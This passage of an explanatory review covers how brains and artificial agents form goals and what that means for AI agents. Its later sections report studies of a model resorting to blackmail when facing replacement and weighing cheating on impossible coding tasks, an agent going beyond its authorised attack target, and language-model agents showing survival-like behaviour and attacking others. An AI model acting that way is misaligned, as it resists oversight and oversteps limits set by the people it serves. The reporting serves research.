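The five plans in Herd and colleagues' model are fixed, so the network can choose among them but can't assemble a new one. Recent recordings suggest how a brain might assemble new plans. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025), Tafazoli and colleagues trained monkeys to switch between three tasks. Two of the tasks required the same judgement about colour, and two required the same set of eye movements. The monkeys' brains used the same patterns of activity for the colour judgement in both colour tasks, and also reused patterns for the eye movements in the two tasks that shared them. Each task connected the relevant judgement to the relevant movements.

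This goes further than the reuse in O'Reilly's theory, where one circuit evaluates many plans in succession. In these recordings, different tasks share parts, so a brain that knows two judgements and two sets of movements could in principle perform four tasks, and one that knows ten of each could perform 100. The monkeys had practised all three tasks, though, so the experiment shows that the brain shares parts between known tasks, but not that it can combine those parts correctly the first time it faces a new task.

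## New goals: how arbitrary things come to motivate

A brain that reuses parts of old tasks can build new plans, but most of the models so far still choose their goals from a fixed list. Emery, the simulated rat, can pursue four rewards, and the landscape model of hungry and thirsty mice has one well for food and one for water. People keep adding new goals, including some that meet no bodily need. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, mention Gareth Wild, who set himself the goal of parking in every space of a supermarket car park.

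If he had a higher goal, such as amusing himself, then something must have selected that goal, and something else must have selected that selector. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) call this regress the "homungoalus" problem in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*. The name comes from the homunculus, an imaginary little person inside the head who would need another person inside his own.

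The regress of needing a goal in order to choose a goal ends when something without a goal of its own makes the choice. In the landscape model, needs and random pushes select the goal, so a mouse can start drinking without first having the goal of making a good choice. But they can select only among wells that already exist. A theory of new goals also has to explain how something like an empty parking space comes to attract people.

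### Value borrowed from needs

Psychologists call food and water primary reinforcers. Money is a secondary reinforcer because it gains its value through repeated association with the things it buys. In reinforcement learning, a token for a drinks machine would gain value just as the simulated office worker's desk did, because it leads to a drink.

*Creating Complex Goals*, a forum post about a 2025 model by Muraven, extends the idea to long-term goals. An infant wants to be close to its caregiver and to explore, but it can't do both. If it learns that a smile can stand in for physical contact, it can crawl away and look back now and then for a smile. Getting the smile then becomes a goal in its own right. Later conflicts produce more abstract compromises, such as winning praise, good grades and a place in society. The model avoids the regress because it doesn't need a planner at the top.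 However, the post supports it with examples from child development, not with an experiment or simulation.

Borrowed value explains why people work for wages better than it explains why they pursue hobbies. Suppose a stamp starts with a value of 8 and the collector never sells or trades it. With a learning rate of 0.5, its value should fall to 4, 2 and then 1 as it repeatedly leads to no reward. Many collectors become keener instead. For some, the reward may be admiration from other collectors, and O'Reilly and colleagues do count impressing people among the things that evolution made rewarding. But admiration doesn't explain goals that people pursue alone and tell nobody about.

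Borrowing value also takes repeated experience, but according to Molinaro and Collins, people can immediately value a new, previously neutral outcome and learn from it if it fits their current goal. They also note that psychologists coined the term "intrinsic reward" after watching monkeys work on complex puzzles for long periods without any external reward.

Some people copy their goals from others. Wearing the same colour T-shirt as a group is often enough to make someone adopt its goals. Copying can explain how stamp collecting spread, but not why the first collector started.

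### Reaching a goal as a reward

If reaching any goal is rewarding, a new goal can motivate someone even if it has never been associated with food or money. Once Wild had decided to fill in his map of the car park, each new space he filled in would have been a small reward.

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, tested this idea on a known quirk of human judgement. Winning $1 feels much better when the alternative was nothing than when it was $10. The usual explanation is range adaptation, in which people rescale each outcome according to the lowest and highest outcomes available in that setting:

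rescaled reward = (outcome − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Molinaro and Collins propose instead that people add a signal for reaching their goal, which in these tasks is to pick the best option on offer:

reward = ω × goal + (1 − ω) × outcome

Here "goal" is 1 if the option was the best available and 0 if it wasn't, and ω (omega) sets how much the goal matters compared with the points.

The two explanations usually predict the same choices, so the researchers designed a task that separates them. Fifty volunteers learned about two sets of three symbols. In both sets, the low symbol gave about 14 points, the middle one about 50 and the high one about 86. After every choice, the volunteers saw what each available symbol would have given. All three symbols of a set appeared together on 20 trials. On another 20 trials, the middle symbol of the first set appeared with only the low one, and the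 middle symbol of the second set appeared with only the high one. The middle symbol was therefore the best option half the time in the first set but never in the second.

Range adaptation gives both middle symbols a value of (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. For the goal model, suppose 50 points count as 0.5, reaching the goal counts as 1, and ω is 0.5. The first middle symbol is then worth 0.75 when it is the best option and 0.25 when it isn't, which averages 0.5, while the second is always worth 0.25.

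When the volunteers later had to choose between the two middle symbols, they picked the first one 76% of the time. They also estimated that it gave about 56 points and the other about 39, although both averaged 50. In the model comparison, the goal model accounted for 83% of the volunteers and range adaptation for 9%. The same pattern appeared in a second group of 55 people, and again in a version of the task that left the unavailable symbols on the screen.

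Older data are less decisive. Molinaro and Collins reanalysed three published data sets covering 935 people. The goal model did better in two, but range adaptation did slightly better (52% against 45%) in the third, which had 60 people. They did not test a rival model in which people value an outcome by its rank among the others. Such a model might explain, without invoking goals, why people prefer a symbol that often wins.

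The experiment supports the idea that success is rewarding, but the modellers had to assume what the volunteers' goal was, and the task more or less supplied it. Unlike homeostatic models, in which the body sets the goal, this model has nothing that sets it. The theory therefore explains why Wild enjoyed each new parking space once he had begun, but not why he began.

### One objective behind every goal

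Moreno-Bote and colleagues stop the regress with a single objective that never changes. For this objective, they favour variety in what the agent does and in what happens to it. Drives such as thirst and goals such as walking to one of two wells come and go because they help to achieve that variety. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, describes this as an inversion of the traditional picture. Curiosity is usually thought to have evolved because it brings in more reward, whereas here reward is a means of staying alive to explore.

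The theory measures variety by entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over everything that could happen, and p is the probability of each possibility. An agent that can do only one thing has an entropy of 0. One that is equally likely to do any of nine things has an entropy of ln 9, or about 2.2. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state as the average, over possible futures, of

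Σ γᵗ [αH(action) + βH(next state)]

where t counts the steps from now. The first term favours situations in which the agent can act in many different ways. The second favours actions with unpredictable results. An agent that maximises this sum follows the "maximum occupancy principle", because it tries to occupy as many different paths through life as it can.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues show that several older theories are approximately versions of the same formula:

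| Theory | What the agent seeks | Change to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum occupancy | Variety in its actions and, optionally, in their results | α is positive, and β is zero or positive |
| Empowerment | Control over what happens next | β is negative, so predictable results are better |
| Information gain | Events that it can learn from | A state is what the agent believes, and β is large |
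| Free-energy principle | Staying close to preferred conditions | No action term, and a penalty for straying from those conditions |

Empowerment, for example, measures how much an agent's actions determine what it will encounter later. A driver has more empowerment than a passenger. The exact definition uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The mutual information between a long series of actions and its results is generally not the sum of the amounts for each part, so a formula that adds up one step at a time can only approximate empowerment. The same problem affects information gain.

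Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent that got no reward for eating. It lived in four connected rooms, each with a food source, and could move in eight directions or stay still. Each step used one unit of energy, and at zero energy it could only stay still forever, which has an entropy of 0. The agent wandered through all four rooms. When its energy ran low, it went to the food with little or no variation in its route, then resumed wandering.

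The agent adopts seeking food as a temporary goal so that it can keep moving. Suppose it has enough energy for two more steps and the food is two steps away. If it walks straight there, it gives up all variety for two steps but can then move freely. With γ = 0.9, and food that keeps it going indefinitely, this plan is worth 0.9² × 2.2/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 17.8. If it moves at random instead, it gets 2.2 + 0.9 × 2.2 ≈ 4.2 and then probably starves.

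An ordinary agent rewarded for food stayed near one food source most of the time, even though the researchers had made its actions random enough to give it the same lifespan. They also applied the principle to a simulated four-legged body. With no reward for any particular movement, it learned to stay upright and walk around, and it sometimes jumped and spun.

Any single fixed objective would end the regress, including the return to a set point in Keramati and Gutkin's model. The advantage of seeking variety has to be that it explains behaviour that bodily needs don't, such as rats choosing to explore a maze rather than stay in a home cage with free food.

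### Noise, dark rooms and roulette

Each version of the formula seems to lead to absurd behaviour in some situation. An agent that seeks information could watch random static on a television indefinitely, because every frame is a surprise. It will keep expecting to learn something as long as it doesn't realise that the static is meaningless.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested a version of this by making one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it moved at random whatever it tried to do. Agents with a larger β spent more time there, but agents that gave more weight to the future (a higher γ) spent less, because they couldn't reliably reach food without control over their movements. They therefore avoided the room because it was dangerous, not because their actions there were pointless. If food were brought to them there, they would have much less reason to leave. With β at zero,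 unpredictable results have no appeal in themselves.

The free-energy principle has the opposite problem. A person who only wanted to stay close to preferred conditions could stay in a dark room with food, water and shelter, and never have a reason to leave. Defenders can reply that active inference, the theory of decision-making based on this principle, also favours observations that reduce uncertainty, so an agent that follows it should explore when much is unknown.

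Moreno-Bote and colleagues favour maximum occupancy but admit that it has its own paradox. A gambler following it would play for ever at a roulette table with an enormous number of possible bets, because every bet is a different action with a different future.

A more serious worry is that the theory could fit anything. Someone who spends forty years collecting stamps looks like a counterexample to a theory based on variety. But a theorist can say that every stamp is a new state, or that the variety is in the collector's thoughts, since the theory counts mental paths as well as physical ones. Moreno-Bote and colleagues see it as a strength that such theories can, in principle, generate every behaviour an agent is capable of. This breadth also makes them hard to refute, unless researchers decide what counts as a state before they look at the behaviour.

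Once researchers fix the states and the weights, the theories do make different predictions. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares several agents in the same 25-square grid, with food sources in opposite corners. The food came and went at random, and an agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. The maximum occupancy agent travelled back and forth between the corners. The active inference agent settled beside one source, much as the dark-room objection predicts. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, partly because it planned only five steps ahead.

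The active inference agent had a setting for how randomly it acted. At the setting where the two agents acted about equally randomly and lived about equally long, the maximum occupancy agent switched between food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the active inference agent 3.8 times. Both agents became less random as their energy fell, so finding that hungry animals behave more predictably would not favor either theory. Counting how often animals travel between two equally good feeding places could help distinguish them.

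So far, the comparison exists only in simulation, and Moreno-Bote helped develop the theory that performed best. Even if animals turned out to switch as often as the theory predicts, the formula would explain little about particular human goals. It gives a person a reason to do something new, but it doesn't explain why Wild chose to park in every space of a car park over countless other new things.

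### What play adds

Children at play often invent goals with pointless difficulties, such as crossing a room without touching the floor. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested whether children accept unnecessary effort when they play. They asked 38 four- and five-year-olds to fetch things in two rooms. In one room, a box of stickers stood at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. In the other, some pencils were in a cup within easy reach and others were high on the wall.

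Each child did one of the tasks to help the experimenter and the other as a game. When helping, 82% of the children took the easy option, but when playing, 66% took a harder one. None of the children who fetched the stickers to help followed the spiral, but 12 of the 19 who did that task as a game did something unnecessary on the way, and one went round five times. The difference was less clear for the pencils, where 37% of the helpers also reached for the wall.

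The players added a rule to the task and then followed it efficiently. All 13 children who chose a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a roundabout way to the stickers kept to the spiral. A formula that rewards random variation would not by itself predict this. However, the experimenter had supplied the target and the spiral, so the children modified a goal more than they invented one.

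Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, suggest that such behaviour might be useful because even a foolish or impossible goal contains information that guides thinking. A child who wants to build a rocket out of cardboard boxes has to work out how to make a tall thing stand up, and can judge each idea by whether it brings the rocket closer. The ideas can outlast the goal, and other people can use them for something else. The child doesn't need to have these long-run benefits in mind, but they could explain why people evolved to find it rewarding to reach almost any goal they have set, as Molinaro and Collins propose they do.

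### Goals as small programs

Davidson and colleagues studied how people put together new goals. They showed volunteers a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game. The researchers translated the resulting 98 games by hand into short computer programs. Each program specifies what the player should do and how to score it, and some also specify how to set up the room or when the game ends. A computer can run the program on a record of someone's movements to calculate their score.

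A simple game might consist of three conditions in order: the player holds a ball, the ball is moving, and it comes to rest in the bin. Replacing "bin" with "bed" gives a different game. With five things to throw, four places to stand and six targets, a person could make 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 games out of 15 familiar parts. Wild's goal can also be built from familiar parts, in this case parking a car and doing something once for every item in a set.

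The volunteers' games shared many parts. When the researchers ignored which objects a game used, they found 126 different structures, and the five most common accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences. Half of the 126 appeared only once, so people also came up with unusual elements. They relied on common sense as well. Their games involved throwing balls and stacking blocks, and a few involved throwing blocks, but none involved stacking balls.

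The researchers then built a model that generates games. It learned to distinguish the volunteers' programs from computer-scrambled versions, which gave it a way to score how human a program seems. Starting from existing programs, it repeatedly changed or recombined their parts and kept the results that scored better or filled a gap in the collection. One of its games was to throw as many balls as possible onto the top shelf in 30 seconds.

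A hundred other people rated a selection of games without knowing where they came from. Some of the model's games had the same general features as one of the volunteers' games, such as the same mix of throwing and stacking. These scored about the same as the volunteers' games on all seven questions, including how fun, creative and human-like they were. On a five-point scale, games with a combination of features that no volunteer had used scored about 1.4 points lower than the volunteers' games for seeming human and about 1 point lower for fun. The parts of these games made sense separately but often did not belong together. For example, one game awarded points for stacked blocks and subtracted points for every golf ball that landed in the bin.

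The model therefore imitates people well near the examples it learned from, and less well when it has to be original. Raters also disagreed considerably, which makes small differences between the groups of games hard to detect. The model's scoring method favours typical games, and raters found games with higher scores less creative. Each volunteer supplied only one game, so the data can't show whether individuals reuse parts of their own games. Davidson and colleagues also doubt that every goal can be written as a program of this kind, since it isn't obvious what program would represent wanting to do well at school.

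A program specifies what counts as success, but a person can understand the rules of a game without wanting to play it. To explain why someone wants to play, the theory also needs something like Molinaro and Collins's reward for reaching a chosen goal, and an account of why that person chose this game.

### Agents that set their own goals

Computer scientists call an artificial agent autotelic (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") if it sets its own goals and learns to reach them. Such an agent proposes a goal, gives itself a reward for reaching it, practises, and chooses what to try next. Choosing well is the hard part, because most goals an agent could propose are either trivial or impossible.

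One solution is to follow learning progress, the change in the agent's success rate over recent attempts. A robot arm might have these records:

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Stack two blocks | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Predict the static on a screen | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A rule that rewards learning progress should lead the arm to practise stacking. The arm would also soon turn away from the noisy television, because it never gets better at predicting the static. The simulated arm in *CURIOUS* chose what to practise in much this way. People seem to do something similar. Molinaro and Collins cite experiments in which people chose activities that were neither too easy nor impossible, and moved on to harder ones as they improved. Learning progress would not explain why people keep parking in new spaces long after they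 have mastered parking.

Autotelic agents have learned skills without external reward, but they have pursued a narrow range of goals. Davidson and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that these goals were often just positions for the agent or an object to reach, or short verbal descriptions. They hoped that programs like theirs would give agents richer goals to practise, but they had not yet connected their game generator to an agent that could play the games.

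Part of that connection now exists. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes a system that turns a sentence, such as a request to knock the green ball into the red one, into a program that scores a simulated attempt. If the program fails to run, the system uses the error message to repair it. An attempt gets partial credit equal to the share of the program's conditions it meets. This helps an agent that is far from succeeding, but it can also reward the wrong thing. If the goal is to pot a ball without touching a cushion, and the program has one condition for each part, a ball that never moves gets half credit. A person still has to supply the sentence, so the system can score an agent's progress toward a new goal but doesn't give the agent a reason to choose it.

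## What the neuroscience implies for artificial agents

Findings about brains fall into three kinds, which matter differently for the design of machines. A finding may be a proof of possibility, because a physical system already does the thing, as birds proved that something heavier than air could fly. It may be a shared solution, which any agent in the same position would need, as aeroplanes and birds both need wings that produce lift. Or it may be an animal fact, which is true because of how animals evolved and has no consequences for machines, such as the fact that birds have feathers.

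Any agent, animal or artificial, that depends on a quantity that can run too low or too high can benefit from keeping it near a set point. A delivery drone, for example, has to keep its battery charged and its motors cool. The particular set points of mammals, such as a body temperature of about 37°C, are specific to animal biology. A language model in a data centre has no such quantity to regulate, because its operators manage the power and cooling.

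The case for separate value maps is weaker. They help when an agent's priorities change faster than it can relearn, and the four-network agent that Dulberg and colleagues built coped better than a single network of the same size. Brains may be proof that separate maps work, but an artificial agent can be just as flexible without them if it takes its goal as an input or predicts what each action will lead to.

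Goal persistence helps both animals and artificial agents when they lose something by switching. If an agent has two tasks of ten steps each and every switch takes one step, finishing one task before starting the other completes them at steps 10 and 21. Alternating after every step completes them at steps 37 and 39. An agent with noisy estimates of two equally good tasks will keep switching unless something makes it persist. The momentum rule that people seem to use looks more specific to animals, since it made players complete fewer suits than a simple planner did.

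O'Reilly gives two reasons for pursuing one goal at a time. An animal has only one body, and it might confuse one plan's drawbacks with another's. These reasons apply less to software, because a program can run as many copies, each with its own goal, and an agent that writes down its plans can record which drawbacks belong to which plan. A robot with one arm is still physically limited in the same way as an animal with one body.

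Bodily grounding is harder to classify. O'Reilly argues that biologically important outcomes, such as food and company, anchor the whole motivational system and stop goals from being arbitrary. Any agent needs some standard of success that it didn't choose for itself, or it would need a goal in order to choose its goals. Having such a standard is therefore a solution that brains and artificial agents share, but the standard doesn't have to come from a body. A programmer's reward rule or a large set of human ratings can also provide it.

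### Is human flexibility still unmatched?

O'Reilly also looked to the brain because human flexibility, he wrote in 2020, "remains unmatched in any artificial system". If so, the brain was the only proof that such flexibility was possible, and copying it was a reasonable thing to try.

His premise has since failed on at least one demanding test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests in abstract reasoning, built a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent has to discover the rules by acting and work out what counts as winning. An earlier report from the same contest, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), lists "goal acquisition" among the abilities the games were meant to require. People could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Later that year, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that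 the model of that name scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

Results on paid work are more mixed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. An agent succeeds if its result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5's successor.

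That still leaves more than half of the projects. The research group Epoch AI also tried six models on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). People therefore remain more dependable across ordinary work, but the claim "unmatched in any artificial system" now needs qualification.

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months counts against the idea that flexible work requires brain-like motivation. The agents that achieved it have no thirst, hunger or physiological set points to maintain. They show that a good deal of flexibility is possible without a body.

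The freelance benchmark hardly tests motivation, so we shouldn't conclude from it that motivation doesn't matter. The client's brief supplies the goal, and the agent never has to decide whether to do the project or whether something else has become more urgent. Those decisions were most of what the woman in the office was doing at four o'clock. The ARC games hide the goal, so the agent has to find it, but a designer still chose it.

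Language models learned from text written by people who get hungry, bored and frustrated. They may have picked up human ways of organising goals from it, in which case their success doesn't show what an agent could do without any trace of human motivation. Nobody can tell from a success rate whether an agent failed because of its motivation, either. To find out, a researcher would have to sort the failed projects into those where the agent lacked a skill and those where it dropped the goal, misread it or stopped too soon.

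The psychologist Amitai Shenhav thinks choosing goals will remain a problem for systems of this kind. Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026) reports a discussion in which he was considering whether a network could learn to select goals without representing their value. He said its designers would have to prepare it for every combination of surroundings and goals. He thought that might work in Atari games, but even brushing one's teeth involves several goals at once and occasional interruptions. The ARC results weaken his claim about preparation, since nobody could have prepared GPT-6 Astra for each of those unfamiliar games. His point about simultaneous goals and interruptions is stronger, and language-model agents have had some of their more revealing failures in such situations.

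### What language-model agents have instead of needs

A language-model agent consists of a model that produces text and a program that carries out the actions the text describes, then feeds the results back to the model. The user or the company that runs the agent gives it a goal in writing. The rest of its direction comes from training. The model first learns to predict human writing, and developers then adjust it with reinforcement learning, rewarding the answers or actions that people or automatic checks rate highly.

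During training, reward strengthens some of a language-model agent's dispositions, such as following instructions, finishing tasks and refusing certain requests. Once in use, the agent normally receives no reward. It acts on those dispositions much as a rat turns left in a maze out of habit, except that the dispositions are general enough to cover tasks it has never seen. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* (Khan, Kasmarik and Barlow, 2018) defines motivation as a mechanism that generates goals between sensing and acting. By that definition, a language-model agent is motivated mainly at the level of subgoals, because it generates its own steps towards a goal that somebody else wrote.

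The written goal stays in the context window, the text the model can consider at one time. On a long job the window fills up, and the usual remedy is to replace the earlier text with a summary, which may leave out why a particular fix failed. GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search the earlier text. This is a fairly direct answer to a problem the landscape model left open, which is how someone who stops to eat a sandwich gets back to the sentence she left.

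**Preferences.** In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and a different group of colleagues tested whether language models have stable preferences of their own. They wrote about 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from small personal gains to events affecting many people, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then fitted a model in which every outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

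P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts a difference into a probability. If A has an average utility of 1, B has an average utility of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time. If a language model's answers were random, or inconsistent from one pair to the next, no set of utilities would fit them.

The fit improved as the models became more capable, and their preferences were more often transitive, which is one of the conditions that Bowling and colleagues require before a reward can represent a goal. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers valued lives in Pakistan more than lives in China, and lives in China more than lives in the United States. No developer is likely to have intended this.

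Consistent answers alone do not show that a model is motivated. The researchers forced the models to choose, which can make a slight preference look like a firm ranking. An agent might also state a preference that never affects what it does. There is a little evidence that such reports are connected with behaviour. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found that the motivation models report varies with the type of task and is associated with differences in how they perform it. A better test would let an agent choose how to spend its time and check whether its stated utilities predicted what it did.

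In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested how well agents keep to a written goal. The agents traded simulated stocks over a long period with a goal stated at the start, while their surroundings pushed them towards a competing one. All of the agents drifted from their goal to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to it almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). Drift was correlated with a tendency to repeat earlier patterns of behaviour, which grew as the text got longer.

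*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, which mostly resisted the pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from its goal, many continued to drift in the same direction. Progress towards a goal strengthens people's commitment to it, whereas these agents' record of past actions can reinforce whatever pattern it contains, including a departure from the goal.

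OpenAI's earlier models could abandon a goal too easily or pursue it too far. OpenAI reports that they sometimes took a message meant to adjust their work as an entirely new goal, and lost track of the original request. When it gave agents a difficult or impossible security task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it was authorised to attack 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Making the earlier models more or less committed to their goals could not have fixed both problems. As with apathetic people, the trouble may lie in judging how well a goal is going.

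In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, as solving extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted, so tasks often grow beyond their original purpose. His evidence is users' experience and his own, not an experiment, but if he is right, a model can be highly skilled and still have a poor grasp of its goal.

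**Emotion-like states.** O'Reilly expected models of motivation to need built-in equivalents of satisfaction, frustration and disappointment to keep them productively engaged. Nobody built these into language models, but training seems to have produced something related. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. They could then measure how strongly a pattern was present in other situations, or add it to the model's activity and see what changed.

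In one test, an early version of the model played an office assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and discovers a damaging secret about the executive responsible. The model used blackmail in 22% of trials. Adding the pattern for desperation raised that rate, and adding the pattern for calm lowered it. In another test, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements. The desperation pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt and peaked as the model considered cheating.

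This looks like the running total of frustration that would make the office worker give up her search, but it leads to cheating as well as giving up. Because the researchers changed the patterns directly, the experiment shows that the patterns affect behaviour. It doesn't show that the model feels anything. The patterns mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the current text and did not last like a mood, whereas hunger persists until the animal eats.

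### Agents with built-in needs

Some researchers have instead given artificial agents motivational mechanisms on purpose. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulated vehicles that search for a hidden target. A "motivational gate" monitors each vehicle's battery and remaining mission time. The further either one moves from its proper range, the more the gate subtracts from the reward, which makes wasteful routes less attractive. A cap on this penalty keeps prediction errors from becoming too large for the vehicle to learn from.

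The vehicles learned faster than standard RL agents and spent less time in areas where they were unsure of their position. But they also had a component that learned which radio signals predicted good or bad places, and another that planned ahead, so these gains can't all be attributed to the gate. Comparisons between motivational mechanisms would be more useful. *Testing Behavioral Theories of Motivation in Atari Agents* (2026) describes an ongoing comparison that adds mechanisms from several theories to the same kind of model-free agent, but it doesn't report full results yet.

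*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* has a clearer result. In its simplest experiment, only one of two agents can reach the food. At each step, that agent either eats to restore its own energy or passes the food to restore its partner's. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step the agent doesn't eat. High energy gives a drive of about 0.05 and low energy a drive of about 3. The simulation ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

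Suppose the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy. The table gives the agent's expected drive one step later, first if it counts only its own need, and then if it adds half of its partner's drive to its own:

| Action | Own need only | Own need plus half the partner's |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 3 ≈ 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3 ≈ 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.37 |

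The selfish agent does better by eating, even though it already has enough energy, because passing the food carries a small risk. The coupled agent does much better by passing it, and on this one-step calculation it will share as long as its partner's drive has a weight above about 0.1.

The simulated agents learned to behave as the table suggests. Over 20 runs of each version, agents that counted only their own need rarely passed the food. Letting them observe their partner's energy made no difference, because they had no reason to use it. Agents whose drive included their partner's need kept both alive. Those that could also see the partner's energy passed food mainly when it was low, while those that couldn't see it passed food very often.

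In a later experiment, the agents had to infer their partner's energy from an outward display, similar to a facial expression. Each agent learned how its own displays corresponded to its own energy, then applied the same rule to its partner. This works because both agents produce their displays in the same way. Machines and people have different bodies, so a machine that judged human distress by its own case could easily be wrong.

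Designers can also describe needs to a language model in words and ask it to keep them in balance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tried this in *BioBlue* (2025), a set of benchmarks in which small language models of the time managed simple quantities over a long series of choices. Some quantities had a target, so that too much was as bad as too little. Others were worth increasing, but each addition brought less benefit. The models often began well, but in some runs they later started to increase a quantity without limit, or focused on one objective and neglected the rest, and they seldom recovered.

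The models evidently understood the instructions, because they followed them for a while. A set point written in a prompt therefore differs from one in an animal, which finds drinking less rewarding once it is no longer thirsty, whether or not it remembers a rule. Much more capable models have appeared since and may do better, so the finding is mainly a warning against assuming that a written limit will hold over a long task.

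### Should anyone build such motives?

One argument for giving artificial agents needs with set points is that an agent that never has enough can be dangerous. An agent that gets 1 point for every pebble has as much reason to collect the millionth as the first. With a squared drive, each pebble is worth less as the agent approaches its set point, and any beyond that point are penalised. Pihlakas and others who work on AI safety have argued that several such needs together would stop an agent from pushing any one aim to extremes.

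The limit is less secure than it looks, because an agent may keep acquiring things to protect its set point. Suppose running out of power gives an agent a drive of 10, and its only generator has a 10% chance of failing, so its expected drive is 1. If generators fail independently, a second one cuts this to 0.1, a third to 0.01 and a fourth to 0.001. Each addition lowers the expected drive, even though the set point is still just a full battery. If each generator also carries a penalty of 0.05, the agent stops at three. A satiable need therefore prevents endless accumulation only when accumulation carries its own penalty, or when the agent ignores very small risks.

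Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes a different case for copying parts of the brain in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a large part, including the cortex, that learns from scratch and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives. He argues that if engineers model a general intelligence on the learning part, they will have to supply the drives, and that without social drives the system could be as callous as a human psychopath. One option is to find out how human social instincts work and install them, perhaps leaving out unwelcome ones such as envy.

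The coupled-need agents support a small part of this, namely that a drive which includes another's need can produce help where information alone does not. They also show that a designer would have to decide in advance whose needs count, how much weight they get, and how the agent detects them. An agent that relied on outward signs of distress might learn to suppress the signs instead of relieving the distress. The simulated agents had no way to do that, but a capable machine among people would. Byrnes accepts that nobody yet knows how the brain produces social instincts.

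Human social drives are also a questionable model for safe agents. O'Reilly mentions voters who disregard their own health and finances out of loyalty to a group. Loyalty, like compassion, makes people put others' interests before their own, but it has also helped start many wars.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes an agent with built-in costs that engineers would write themselves. Three of its parts bear on motivation. An "intrinsic cost" measures how bad the agent's present condition is, much as drive does in Keramati and Gutkin's model. A critic learns to predict that cost in future situations. A planner uses the agent's model of the world to look for the actions that should lead to the lowest cost. Learning can't alter the intrinsic cost, a restriction LeCun considers necessary to keep the agent from drifting into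 bad behaviour.

A fixed cost guards against one kind of drift, but, as with fixed rewards, the agent can't learn to care about anything the engineers leave out. Simple costs, such as one for excessive force in a robot's arm, are practical, but a cost for harming people would have to detect harm in circumstances the engineers never imagined. Because the critic is learned, it can also make bad forecasts even when the underlying cost is right.

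The main objection to giving agents needs is that they may try to preserve themselves. If an agent's drive rises when its power runs low, it may treat being switched off as the worst thing that can happen to it. Masumori and Ikegami looked for this tendency in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) by placing language models in a simulated world where agents used up energy and died when it ran out. When told to fetch a treasure beyond a deadly poison zone, many agents turned back, and compliance fell from 100% to 33%. Where food was extremely scarce, some of the strongest models attacked other agents in more than 80% of cases.

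The agents' training had not given them a need for energy, but describing one in words was enough to produce behaviour resembling self-preservation, perhaps because their training data contained so many stories about survival. So omitting needs from an agent's design doesn't guarantee that it will allow shutdown. An agent with any unfinished task already has some reason to stay running, but a built-in need would add a reason that remains after the task is over.

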